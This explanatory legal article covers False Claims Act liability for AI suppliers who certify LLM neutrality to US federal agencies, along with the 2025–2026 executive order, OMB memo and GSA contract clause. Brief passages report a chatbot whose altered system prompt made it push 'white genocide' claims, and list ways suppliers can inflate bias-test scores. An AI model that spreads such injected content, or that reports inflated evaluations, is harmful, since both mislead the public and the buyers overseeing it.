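# Legal liability for false attestations about probabilistic AI models

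## How can a false statement about an AI model create legal liability?

The False Claims Act (FCA) is the main US civil statute against defrauding the federal government. A person who knowingly asks the government for money on false grounds owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each request. Federal agencies now buy access to large language models (LLMs), which are AI models that learn from large amounts of text and write answers to prompts. The agencies ask suppliers to certify how those models behave and how the developers trained them. A certification, or attestation, is a formal statement to a buyer that a fact is true or that a product meets a requirement. If the statement is false, the FCA may apply.

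A hypothetical supplier bids to sell an agency a chatbot to answer questions from the public. With its bid, it signs a one-line certificate stating, "The model is politically neutral." It wins the contract and invoices the agency $40,000 at the end of each month. In the fourth month, a citizen asks about a disputed tax, and the chatbot gives an answer that favours one party. An hour later, it gives a balanced answer to the same question. Whether the supplier has defrauded anyone depends partly on why the two answers differ.

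### Why the same model gives different answers

An LLM generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every possible next token. The software converts these scores into probabilities and uses them to pick a token at random, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the highest-scoring token. At temperature T, a token with score z has a probability proportional to exp(z/T). If there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the first is picked 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. Its probability approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. The model computes each new token from the text so far, so a single early pick can change the rest of the answer.

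The wording of a question can also change a model's answer. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested the effect of swapping one contested term for another while keeping the substance of the question the same. The swap reversed the model's position in 16.9% of matched pairs for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and in 4.2% for closed models. The system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation and that users normally do not see, can affect the answer too. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) cites work by Bućan and colleagues in which a persona in the system prompt determined the political answer, regardless of the model.

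On May 14, 2025, someone changed the prompt of the bot through which xAI's chatbot Grok replies to users on X. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounts how the bot began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. xAI called the change unauthorised. Such a change requires no retraining, so a certificate about "the model" could stay true of its parameters while the service that the agency pays for behaves quite differently.

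A provider may also change a model without changing its name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses its title phrase for changes that affect what users see but are not publicly disclosed, whether the provider changed the parameters, the system prompt, a safety filter or the routing of requests. Some version changes are disclosed. DeepSeek's release notes, for example, list ten releases in nineteen months under the single name "deepseek-chat". But none of the nine model developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined published enough for an outsider to verify that the model on offer was the one in its safety evaluation. The host can also change a model's behaviour. Microsoft's Azure service applies a default content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own service does not, so an agency that buys through a cloud company may get behaviour that the developer never tested.

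Changes of this kind are fairly common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly monitoring of 189 endpoints, the addresses to which customers' software sends prompts, for more than four months. It found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Most of them may have had no effect on anything a buyer cares about, since the method detects very small shifts. Other changes are larger. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. If the imaginary supplier resells another company's model, it may not know that the model it certified in its bid is no longer the one it supplies.

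Some variation remains even when an engineer fixes the version and the prompts and sets the temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the most likely token. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. A forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives the example that (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Servers process several users' prompts together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. Willison (2025) quotes the company's conclusion that nearly all LLM services give varying output mainly because server load, and therefore batch size, varies. The company ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. After a fix that slowed the system down,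 it got the same answer every time.

These rounding differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost tied for first. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared a small model's choices when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. The leading token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, and all 62 were near-ties. But one changed token can change the rest of an answer, and in a separate test on school mathematics problems, 53.8% of the answers diverged. They also found that the effect disappeared at certain text lengths. A supplier who happened to test at one of those lengths would find the model perfectly stable and could certify this in good faith.

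Other parts of the system that runs a model have similar effects. Du, Khan and colleagues got different outputs from the same model, prompt and hardware by changing the number format (*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, 2026). Verma replaced one software component and saw the text change on 39 to 55% of prompts (*Inference for Reasoning Models*, 2026). A chatbot can phrase the same balanced answer in many ways, so different text does not necessarily mean a different position, and Verma measures the two separately. But behaviour can also change. Verma cites a survey by Pape and colleagues in which the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model break its rules, shifted by 8.9 percentage points when only the software running the model changed.

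The two answers the citizen received could have an innocent cause, such as a random draw or a busy server, or they could result from a decision someone at the supplier made. No one can tell which from the text of the answers, and the law treats the two cases very differently.

### The elements of a False Claims Act case

The U.S. Code's *False claims* section, 31 U.S.C. 3729, sets the liability rules. Clause (a)(1)(A) covers anyone who knowingly presents "a false or fraudulent claim for payment or approval", or causes someone else to present one. Clause (a)(1)(B) covers anyone who knowingly makes or uses "a false record or statement material to a false or fraudulent claim". In the example, the monthly invoice is the claim and the certificate is the record or statement. The Congressional Research Service's *False Claims Act Enforcement Involving Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Programs* (2026)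 lists four elements that the government, or a private person suing on its behalf, must prove: a claim, its falsity, the defendant's knowledge (scienter), and materiality.

Under the False Claims Act, a claim is any request or demand for money that reaches a federal officer, employee or agent. It also covers requests to a contractor or grantee if the government supplies any part of the money and the recipient is to spend it on the government's behalf or to advance a government programme. A supplier that sells through a reseller can therefore still be liable. The Supreme Court read the definition broadly in *Wisconsin Bell v. United States ex rel. Heath* (2025), a case about subsidies that passed through an intermediary. According to the case archive Oyez, the Act applied because at least some of the money had entered and left the federal treasury. There must still be a request for payment,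 so a supplier that signs a false certificate but loses the bid and never sends an invoice has presented no claim.

Congress did not define "false" or "fraudulent" in the False Claims Act, so in *Universal Health Servs. v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016) the US Supreme Court relied on the common law of fraud, which judges had developed over centuries of private disputes. Those rules treat some misleading omissions as misrepresentations, which matters a good deal for AI suppliers.

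A falsehood is material if it has "a natural tendency to influence" payment or is capable of influencing it. Knowledge includes reckless disregard of the truth as well as actual knowledge, and the plaintiff need not prove a specific intent to defraud. All four elements must be present. The slanted answer about the tax is some evidence that the certificate was false, but it is not evidence of what the supplier knew when it sent the bill.

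### Express certification, fraudulent inducement and implied certification

Lawyers use three theories to connect a false statement to a claim for payment, and the same facts can support more than one.

The simplest case is express certification, in which a contractor states that it complies with a requirement when it does not. Suppose the agency's payment form requires the contractor to confirm each month that its chatbot remains politically neutral, and the contractor ticks the box although its own tests show the chatbot favouring one party. The false statement is on the form itself, so the dispute will be about what "neutral" meant and who had seen the tests.

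In fraudulent inducement, the supplier wins the contract by lying in its bid. Its later invoices may be accurate about the month, the price and the fact that the chatbot was running, and still be fraudulent, because without the lie the government would not have been paying this supplier at all. *Escobar* cites *United States ex rel. Marcus v. Hess* (1943), in which contractors had misrepresented that their bids were free of collusion. The government's money would never have gone to them had its agents known the truth. For the chatbot, this theory depends on whether the model was neutral when the supplier bid. If it was, and a silent update changed it in the third month, the supplier did not obtain the contract by a lie, and the plaintiff needs another theory.

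That other theory may be implied certification, in which the contractor requests payment without disclosing a breach, even though it never falsely states that it complied. Suppose a supplier's invoice reads "politically neutral assistant, one month of service". During that month, its engineers rewrote the system prompt, saw in testing that the chatbot now favoured one party, and left it running. The supplier did provide a month of service, but the invoice's description is misleading because it omits the bias the engineers found.

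According to K&L Gates' *The Expanding False Claims Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing for contractors, the Justice Department increasingly examines what contractors certify as well as what they bill, and statements in proposals, questionnaires and compliance reports can expose them to liability even when their billing was in order.

### Universal Health Services v. Escobar

Before 2016, the federal appeals courts disagreed about implied certification. One rejected it outright, and others accepted it only for requirements that the government had expressly labelled conditions of payment. A 2016 case about mental health care settled the disagreement.

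Yarushka Rivera, a teenager in Massachusetts, received counselling for several years at a clinic owned by a subsidiary of Universal Health Services. Medicaid, the joint federal and state health programme for poor and disabled people, paid for it. In 2009 Rivera had an adverse reaction to a drug prescribed at the clinic for bipolar disorder, began having seizures, and died of one that October, aged 17. A counsellor at the clinic later told Rivera's mother and stepfather, Carmen Correa and Julio Escobar, that few of the staff were licensed. Only one of the five professionals who had treated Rivera was properly licensed. The person who made the diagnosis had a doctorate from an unaccredited internet college, and the supposed psychiatrist who prescribed the drug was a nurse without authority to prescribe unsupervised. The clinic had billed Medicaid under codes for services such as individual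 and family therapy, and staff had obtained identification numbers corresponding to job titles they were not qualified to hold.

Correa and Escobar sued under the FCA. The trial court dismissed the case because, with an irrelevant exception, the rules the clinic had broken were not conditions of payment. The appeals court revived it, and the US Supreme Court unanimously accepted that a contractor can be liable for implied certification, at least if its claim meets two conditions. First, the contractor must describe what it supplied in specific terms, rather than only ask for money. Second, that description must be a misleading half-truth because the contractor did not disclose that it had broken a material requirement. The billing codes met both conditions, because anyone who read that a social worker had counselled a teenager would assume that the social worker had the required qualifications.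 The Court compared this to a property seller who tells the buyer about two planned roads nearby but not about a third that might cut through the land.

Because the case arrived on a motion to dismiss, the justices took the family's allegations as true. They made no finding of liability and sent the case back to the lower courts under a demanding test of materiality. They also declined to decide whether every invoice implies that the sender is entitled to the money, so the wording of an AI supplier's bill matters. The Court left open whether an invoice with only a contract number and a sum makes that claim. An invoice that describes a "politically neutral assistant" looks much more like the clinic's billing codes.

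The rule on half-truths does not apply to every federal law against false statements. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), a borrower mentioned a $110,000 loan but not the money borrowed later. The Court held that the criminal statute in that case punishes false statements but not true, misleading ones, as Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* explains. Clause (A) of the FCA goes further because it also contains the word "fraudulent". Clause (B) refers only to a "false" record or statement, so a supplier whose certificate was literally true might cite *Thompson* in defending a claim under it.

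### Breach of contract and fraud

A model's failure to meet a contract requirement does not by itself make the supplier liable for fraud. The Supreme Court said in *Escobar* that the False Claims Act is not a vehicle for punishing "garden-variety breaches of contract", and a supplier can breach a contract without noticing that its LLM no longer complies. For example, the contract may require neutral answers, and an update by the model's developer may make some of them partisan. The agency has then not received what it paid for and can demand a repair, withhold money or end the contract, depending on the terms. But it has no fraud case against a supplier that neither knew of the change nor recklessly ignored the signs of it.

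The supplier's legal position changes when it makes a claim despite knowing of evidence against it. Suppose that in the fifth month the supplier tests the assistant and finds that 12 of 100 answers on tax policy favour one party. A manager reads the result, and the next invoice again describes the assistant as neutral. The model's behaviour and the breach are the same as the month before, but the supplier has now told its customer something it has reason to believe is untrue.

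A certificate often mixes statements of fact with promises. "The model is neutral" is a statement about the present that can be false on the day of signing, while "the model will remain neutral" is a promise. Breaking a promise is ordinarily only a breach of contract, unless the supplier never meant to keep it or knew that it could not. A supplier that understands how sampling works, and still promises that no answer will ever take a side, may have trouble claiming later that it did not expect a partisan answer.

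### Three tests for a certification

A certification can support a case of this kind only if it could be true, someone can show that it is false, and a court would enforce it. Probably no LLM could satisfy "The model is politically neutral", read as a claim about every answer to every possible prompt. A model could satisfy a statement that at most 2% of its answers to a fixed list of questions take a side, if the statement names the model version and system prompt. Showing that a statement is false requires an agreed measure and access to the system as it stood at the time, but an unannounced update may have removed that system months before a dispute begins. Even a provably false certificate creates no liability under the FCA if the agency would have paid regardless, or if nobody at the supplier knew or had reason to check.

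## What do public buyers ask AI suppliers to certify?

The federal rules on buying LLMs consist of an executive order, a memorandum from the White House budget office and a contract clause that went through three versions in 2026. They do not require a certificate as blunt as "The model is politically neutral." Over fifteen months, their emphasis shifted from the model's outputs to the supplier's efforts and disclosures. A plaintiff would need different evidence to refute statements about each of these.

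### Executive Order 14319

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on July 23, 2025. It sets two Unbiased AI Principles for the LLMs that federal agencies buy. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) quotes both.

Under the truth-seeking principle, an LLM must be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". It must prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

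The principle of ideological neutrality has two rules. The first is that LLMs must be neutral and nonpartisan, and must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". The second is that developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs, unless the user's prompt calls for those judgments or the user can readily find them.

The difference matters for the agency chatbot whose answer about a tax favoured one party. If the slant came from a random draw, the answer is some evidence that the tool is not neutral, but nobody encoded a judgment on purpose. If an engineer wrote a system prompt telling the model to favour that party, that breaks the rule about developers, though perhaps not if the agency's users can read the prompt. Because the word "manipulate" suggests a purpose, a supplier could argue that even the rule about the tool covers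 only deliberate slant.

The order requires agencies to buy only models that follow the principles, as Will (2026) explains in *‘Hallelujah’*. A supplier takes on a duty only when an agency writes one into a contract.

### OMB memorandum M-26-04

The order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending. Its director, Russell Vought, issued memorandum M-26-04 on December 11, 2025. The memorandum applies to executive and military departments, independent agencies and wholly owned government corporations, and covers any LLM they procure, however they deploy or modify it. National security systems are exempt, although Vought encourages agencies to apply the requirements to them where practicable. Free open-source models are also exempt, but agencies should check them against the principles before use.

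The memorandum covers LLMs built into other products, but not AI that a contractor happens to use for its own administration. An agency that buys security software with a built-in LLM must therefore ask about that LLM, even though, according to a footnote, truth-seeking probably matters more than neutrality in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

Every LLM solicitation after December 11, 2025 must include contract terms on compliance with the principles. Agencies should also add these terms to existing contracts where practicable, before exercising an option to extend. The memorandum does not supply the wording, so one agency could ask only for documents and another for a signed statement of neutrality. The imaginary supplier might sign its one-line certificate in response to the second kind of request.

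Agencies must always request four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which separates appropriate from inappropriate uses of the product;
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training process, the known risks and the model's scores on standard tests;
- resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, for which a general inbox is enough.

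None of these requires the supplier to state that its model is neutral, but a card does contain statements of fact. If a supplier measures one score and reports a better one, the card is false regardless of how "neutral" is defined.

An agency can ask for more if its planned use calls for it, as a chatbot that serves the public might. The optional list covers training steps that affect the factual accuracy of outputs, the kinds of output that safety filters block, and the supplier's use of red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad outputs. It also covers system prompts, particularly the instructions for questions on which reliable information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation. Suppliers may have to name any country outside the United States where training or development took place and disclose any change they made to comply with a foreign regulation.

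An agency may request the results and methods of the supplier's own bias evaluations. The memorandum's example is a test that uses pairs of prompts on political topics. The agency may also request benchmark scores that compare the model's behaviour on ambiguous and straightforward questions. If the supplier did not develop the model, the agency can ask what the supplier added, such as filters, system prompts or fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). Agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces.

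Vought recognises that a reseller may know little about the model it sells. How much it can find out depends on whether the developer cooperates, so the honest answer to a question about training may be that the developer has not told it. Giving a confident answer could be riskier than leaving the question blank.

The memorandum also directs agencies to label the relevant requirements as material to payment. It expires on December 11, 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise. A contract term written under it would presumably remain in force after that, since the supplier's duty comes from the contract.

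### The March 2026 draft of the GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that many other federal agencies use, so its standard terms reach a large part of the market. In March 2026 it published a draft clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, for contracts for AI capabilities. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026) required a contractor to "make commercial efforts" to ensure that its system followed the Unbiased AI Principles. The draft did not define commercial efforts.

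The draft also changed the principles slightly. It named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of an ideological dogma, and it left out the executive order's exception for judgments that users ask for or can readily find. Under this wording, a supplier could not have excused a partisan system prompt by showing it to users.

The government could test the deployed system at any time against its own benchmarks, which it did not have to disclose. If an agency terminated the contract for cause because the contractor violated the principles, the contractor owed reasonable decommissioning costs, with no upper limit. The contractor was also responsible for its AI provider's compliance with the clause, even if the provider had no contract with the government.

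The draft contained one certification in the strict sense. At the end of the contract, the contractor had to delete all government data and "certify deletion to the Contracting Officer in writing". A related term barred the contractor from using that data to train or improve AI models for anyone else.

### The June 2026 draft

GSA published a revised draft on June 17 and took comments until August 3 (GSA, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology*, 2026). The new version covered only contracts in which an LLM would process government data, but it was much stricter in one respect. It dropped the words "commercial efforts", so contractors would have had to ensure compliance with the principles (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). That comes close to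 requiring a guarantee that no supplier can give for a model that samples its answers.

The June draft kept the undisclosed government benchmarks and the ban on intentionally embedding partisan or ideological judgments. Its duties applied to the whole supply chain, including developers, operators and integrators who might have no contract with the government (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*).

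Other changes favoured suppliers. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists written notice and a chance to fix a problem before termination for cause, an exception for trade secrets, and a cap on decommissioning costs. According to the law firm PilieroMazza, the contracting officer, who manages the contract for the government, would fill in the cap's percentage, which the proposed clause left blank.

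Many suppliers still objected to the principles. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that complained about the draft. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement said in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that contractors who only build other companies' models into their products cannot guarantee that those models are neutral. ACT (2026), a trade association of app developers, worried that the principles might cover ordinary, good-faith decisions about training data. This worry has some basis, because every developer intentionally chooses which texts to include and leave out, and a critic can call almost any such choice ideological.

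### The final clause

According to the law blog Inside Government Contracts, GSA announced the final text on September 28, 2026, and it took effect on October 19. GSA issued it as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its own purchasing regulations for a category of contracts before completing formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use it in new contracts immediately and could add it to existing ones at their discretion.

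GSA has dropped the duty to ensure compliance with the principles and the ban on encoding ideological judgments. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes the replacement, under which a contractor must make "reasonable efforts", when designing, training and configuring the LLM, to have it answer factual questions and prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. In the same sentence, GSA writes that the contractor "must acknowledge uncertainty" where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. A plaintiff could read this second "must" as an absolute duty outside the reasonable-efforts standard, although a contractor has a good argument that GSA meant the standard to cover the whole sentence.

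Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, greeted the change with "Hallelujah". Will quotes Tillipman's view that it reflects "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". But contractors must still provide documentation and testing methods tied to the principles on request, even though the clause no longer sets those principles out. M-26-04 also still requires agencies to include terms on the principles in their LLM contracts. An agency that thinks the GSA clause is too weak for this purpose could write a stricter term.

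The government also kept its right to run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content". It can now suspend use of the LLM at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension until the contractor had dealt with the performance problems. Decommissioning costs after a termination for cause are now capped at 25% of the affected order's value. If the imaginary supplier's order runs for a year at $40,000 a month, it is worth $480,000 and the cap is $120,000. The cap does not limit damages for fraud.

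The final clause applies when an agency buys a chatbot, an agentic system or another product in which an LLM is a material feature and government data is an input or output. It does not apply to a contractor's purely internal use of AI. Its duties also apply to subcontractors that handle government data. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, adds that contractors must use best efforts to vet and oversee those subcontractors, and must demonstrate compliance partly through "subcontractor attestations".

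### What kind of promise each duty is

| Kind of duty | What the supplier must do | Where it appears | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Supply a truthful, neutral model | Executive Order 14319; March and June GSA drafts | Principle for agencies; draft contract term |
| Intent | Not encode ideological judgments on purpose | Executive Order 14319; March and June GSA drafts | Principle for agencies; draft contract term |
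| Effort | Use reasonable efforts to make the LLM accurate and objective | Final GSA clause | Contract term |
| Training | Describe steps that affect factual accuracy, and any training abroad | M-26-04, if the agency asks | Disclosure |
| Documents | Provide a use policy and a model, system or data card | M-26-04, always | Disclosure |
| Test methods | Explain how it tests against the principles | Final GSA clause, on request | Disclosure |
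| Notice | Report harmful changes within seven days and material violations within 72 hours | Final GSA clause | Contract term |
| Data deletion | Delete government data and document the deletion | Final GSA clause | Written record |
| Subcontractors | Show compliance with the help of their attestations | Final GSA clause | Attestation |

Most of the duties in force are contract terms or disclosures. A contractor that accepts the GSA clause promises to make reasonable efforts but does not state that its model is objective today. If it does nothing to improve the model's accuracy, it breaches the contract. A fraud case also requires a false or misleading statement, such as a report describing tests that nobody ran or an invoice that misleads by omitting this failure.

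Lawyers sometimes confuse being responsible for a provider's compliance with having to certify it. The law firm Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs, and reads the March draft as requiring that company to certify that its AI provider complies with every provision. The draft's wording only made the contractor responsible for the provider's adherence. The contractor would have to answer for a breach, but would not have to sign a statement that there was none. A plaintiff might still argue that each invoice implied such a statement.

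The subcontractor attestation in the final clause is closer to a true certification. Suppose a developer attests to the imaginary supplier that it deletes government prompts after 30 days, when in fact it keeps them. The supplier passes the attestation to the agency and sends its invoice in good faith. The developer could be liable for causing the supplier to present a false claim, even though it never billed the government itself.

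The deletion duty has become slightly less formal since March. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) reports that the contractor must now document the deletion in writing, and that the deletion must cover "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches". Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent pieces of text. Replacing certification with documentation probably makes little difference under the FCA, which covers false records as well as false statements. Deletion, unlike neutrality, is also a yes-or-no fact about particular files.

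A contractor must report, within seven calendar days, a material change that materially increases output bias, weakens safety guardrails, or makes the outputs less truthful. Zava notes that the period starts when the contractor identifies the change. A supplier that tests every night could therefore owe a notice within a week of an unannounced update, while one that never tests might owe none. If another company retires the underlying model, which a reseller cannot control, the contractor has five business days from receiving that company's notice to tell the agency. In other cases, the contractor must use reasonable efforts to let the agency try a successor alongside the old model, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one.

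### Suppliers that evaluate themselves

Much of the information in these disclosures comes from suppliers' tests of their own products. M-26-04 lets an agency ask for a supplier's bias results, but the supplier usually chooses the questions, the scoring method and the model version. A low rate of slanted answers could mean that the model is balanced or that the questions were easy. Zava objects to buyers relying on suppliers' tests in private contracts and advises them to keep control of both the test cases and how answers are judged.

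The government's right to run its own tests partly answers this objection. The right covers the system as deployed and configured for government users, so the tests would include the system prompt and filters, which a developer's published scores may leave out. The contractor must use best efforts to supply the testing tools. But the clause does not require the government to test, and an agency that lacks the staff or does not know what to ask would still depend on the supplier's account.

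Government testing has critics too. The software industry group BSA objected to "undisclosed, bespoke government standards" and asked for widely available evaluation methods. A developer that knows the test questions can train its model to pass them, which is a reason to keep them secret, but a supplier cannot sensibly certify that it meets a standard it has never seen. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, supports testing for bias but told Will that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the advocacy group Center for Democracy & Technology considers the final clause less open to political abuse than the drafts, though an official could still use it to pressure a supplier.

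### California and the White House accord

In March 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom's Executive Order N-5-26 directed state departments to recommend certifications in which AI companies would attest to and explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. A statement that a company has a certain safeguard is easier to check than a statement that its model is unbiased, because an investigator can ask for the policy and records of its use. But the buyer learns less from it, since a company can have a policy against bias and still have a biased model. A false certificate to a California agency would ordinarily fall under the state's false claims law, though the federal False Claims Act could also apply if federal money helped pay for the contract.

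The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is voluntary. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. A company that misses the deadline breaks a public promise, but the FCA does not apply because the company has not claimed payment from an agency based on that promise. That would change if the company won a contract by stating in its bid that an outside auditor had already reviewed its controls, when it had never hired one.

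## When is a statement about a probabilistic model false?

One slanted answer about a tax disproves some claims a supplier might make about its chatbot, but not others. In *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement*, Fina and Suzor expect most False Claims Act cases against AI contractors to concern inflated claims about what a model can do, and point out that courts will soon have to define falsity for AI. Until then, judges will have to apply rules from cases about hospices, drug prices and armed guards.

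The table sorts suppliers' statements into seven kinds. "X" stands for an unwanted behaviour, such as taking a side, except in the last row, where it stands for whatever the supplier promises. "Test population" means the prompts, settings and model version that the supplier's claimed rate covers.

| Statement | What makes it true | Does one bad output refute it? | Legal character |
|---|---|---|---|
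| "The model never does X" | No answer it can give does X | Yes | Fact |
| "The model does X less than r of the time" | The rate across the test population is below r | No | Fact |
| "The model scored s on test T" | The supplier ran T and got s | No | Fact, but it can mislead as a half-truth |
| "We made reasonable efforts" | The work took place and was adequate | No | Part fact, part opinion |
| "We did not intend X" | Nobody responsible for the model aimed at X | No | Fact about a state of mind |
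| "The model is neutral" | The model fits the meaning that the contract or a court gives the word | Rarely | Disputed between fact and opinion |
| "The model will do X" | The supplier means to keep its word | No, though it may breach the contract | Promise, false only if insincere when made |

### "The model never does X"

The statement that a model never slants its answers is false if the model could give even one slanted answer, however rarely. If each answer independently has a chance p of being slanted, the chance of at least one slanted answer in N answers is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is one in 100,000, that chance is about 10% after 10,000 answers, 63% after 100,000 and 95% after 300,000. A supplier that tested 1,000 prompts before signing the statement would have had a 99% chance of seeing no slanted answers.

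Real answers are not fully independent. If one odd wording always triggers the slant, the failures will cluster among the people who use that wording. At the same average failure rate, clustering makes a given month less likely to have any failures, but a month that has one will probably have several.

The way an LLM picks its words also makes it hard to justify a statement that the model "never" produces a certain text. The sampling formula gives every token a probability above zero, however small, so every possible text has one too. Many services discard the least likely tokens before sampling, which rules out some texts, but nobody can list which ones for every prompt. A supplier can more safely say "never" about ordinary software around the model. For example, "The service never displays a number in the format of a Social Security number" can be true if a filter deletes every such string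 before the user sees it.

The "never" statement is legally the simplest of the seven. One slanted answer proves it false, provided the answer came from the system the supplier described and not from a later version. But falsity is only one element of the case. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had said in an older case that the Act is aimed at lies and not at scientific errors. Writing for the same court in *Winter v. Gardens Regional Hosp. & Med. Ctr* (2020), Judge Bennett explained that a "scientifically untrue" statement is still false, although the speaker may escape liability for lack of knowledge.

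### "The model does X less than r of the time"

A single bad answer cannot refute a claim about a rate. If the supplier certifies that fewer than 2% of the chatbot's answers take a side, and the chatbot gives 100,000 answers in a month, almost 2,000 of them could take a side without making the certificate false. The citizen who got the slanted tax answer may have received one of these.

Whether a stated error rate is true depends on which questions it covers. Suppose 90% of the public's questions are about routine matters such as forms and opening hours, and the chatbot slants 0.5% of its answers to them. The other 10% are about disputed policies, and it slants 9% of its answers to those. The overall rate is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 9%, or 1.35%. The supplier's claim that the rate is below 2% is then true of the public's questions as a whole but false of those about disputed policies, where neutrality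 matters. If the certificate doesn't name a population, a court must decide which one the parties meant before it can decide whether the claim is true. It is then a statistical question how many slanted answers would refute the stated rate.

The Justice Department has already based fraud allegations on failure rates. Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2025 Year-End Update* (2026) describes settlements of $8 million and $38.5 million with two makers of knee implants. The government alleged that each company knew its devices were failing more often than was acceptable or normal, so they were not "reasonable and necessary" and Medicare should not have paid for them. One failed knee would have proved nothing, since any implant fails in some patients. The companies settled, so no court decided what failure rate was acceptable. A contract can avoid that dispute by stating the acceptable rate, r.

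### "The model scored s on test T"

A supplier's statement that its chatbot scored 94 on a test is true if the supplier ran the test and got that score, regardless of how the chatbot performs afterwards. It is false if the supplier never ran the test or altered the result. Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that two asphalt companies agreed in February 2026 to pay $30 million over government allegations that, for more than a decade, they had skipped required tests on mixes for federally funded roads and submitted data copied from earlier reports.

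An accurately reported score can mislead too. Suppose the chatbot's true average on a neutrality test is 90 points, and its score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 2. A supplier that runs the test 20 times and reports only the best result will, on average, report about 94. A supplier might instead train the model on the test questions, test it without the system prompt that the agency's users get, or run four tests and mention only the one the model passed. A buyer would probably draw the wrong conclusion from any of these scores.

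*Escobar*'s rule on half-truths covers some of these cases, if the supplier made a specific representation and did not disclose that it had broken a material requirement. *Escobar at Ten* (Benedetto, McHale and Schapiro, 2026) finds that courts tend to treat a representation as specific if it gives concrete information about the type, quality or quantity of what the government is buying. "Scored 94 on test T" meets that standard, but a generic certification such as "complies with all applicable requirements" does not.

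The second condition is harder for a plaintiff to meet, because choosing a flattering test may not break any requirement. If the agency used its power under M-26-04 to request the results of the supplier's bias evaluations, and the supplier handed over one result out of four, the supplier withheld something it had to provide. If the agency asked for nothing and the supplier volunteered the score in its bid, the plaintiff would have to argue from the general law of fraud that the score was a misleading half-truth. *Escobar* does not rule out this argument, since the Supreme Court did not say that every claim must meet the two conditions.

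Benedetto and colleagues report that most lower courts treat both conditions as compulsory. The Fourth Circuit did not in *United States v. Triple Canopy*, where a security company had billed for guards at an airbase in Iraq who had not met the contract's marksmanship standard. The invoices listed only the number of guards and their hours, but the court allowed the case to proceed because anyone reading the invoices would probably have assumed that the guards met the contract's core requirements. An AI supplier that fails an agreed neutrality test and then bills for "one month of chatbot service" would face a similar argument in the Fourth Circuit, though it might have a good defence elsewhere.

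### "We made reasonable efforts"

The final GSA clause requires a supplier to make reasonable efforts, and the supplier may later state that it did. That statement would combine a fact with an opinion. Records can confirm or contradict that the supplier reviewed its training data or tested for slanted answers, but whether that work was enough is a judgment. A slanted answer is weak evidence on either point, since a model can still have faults after careful work.

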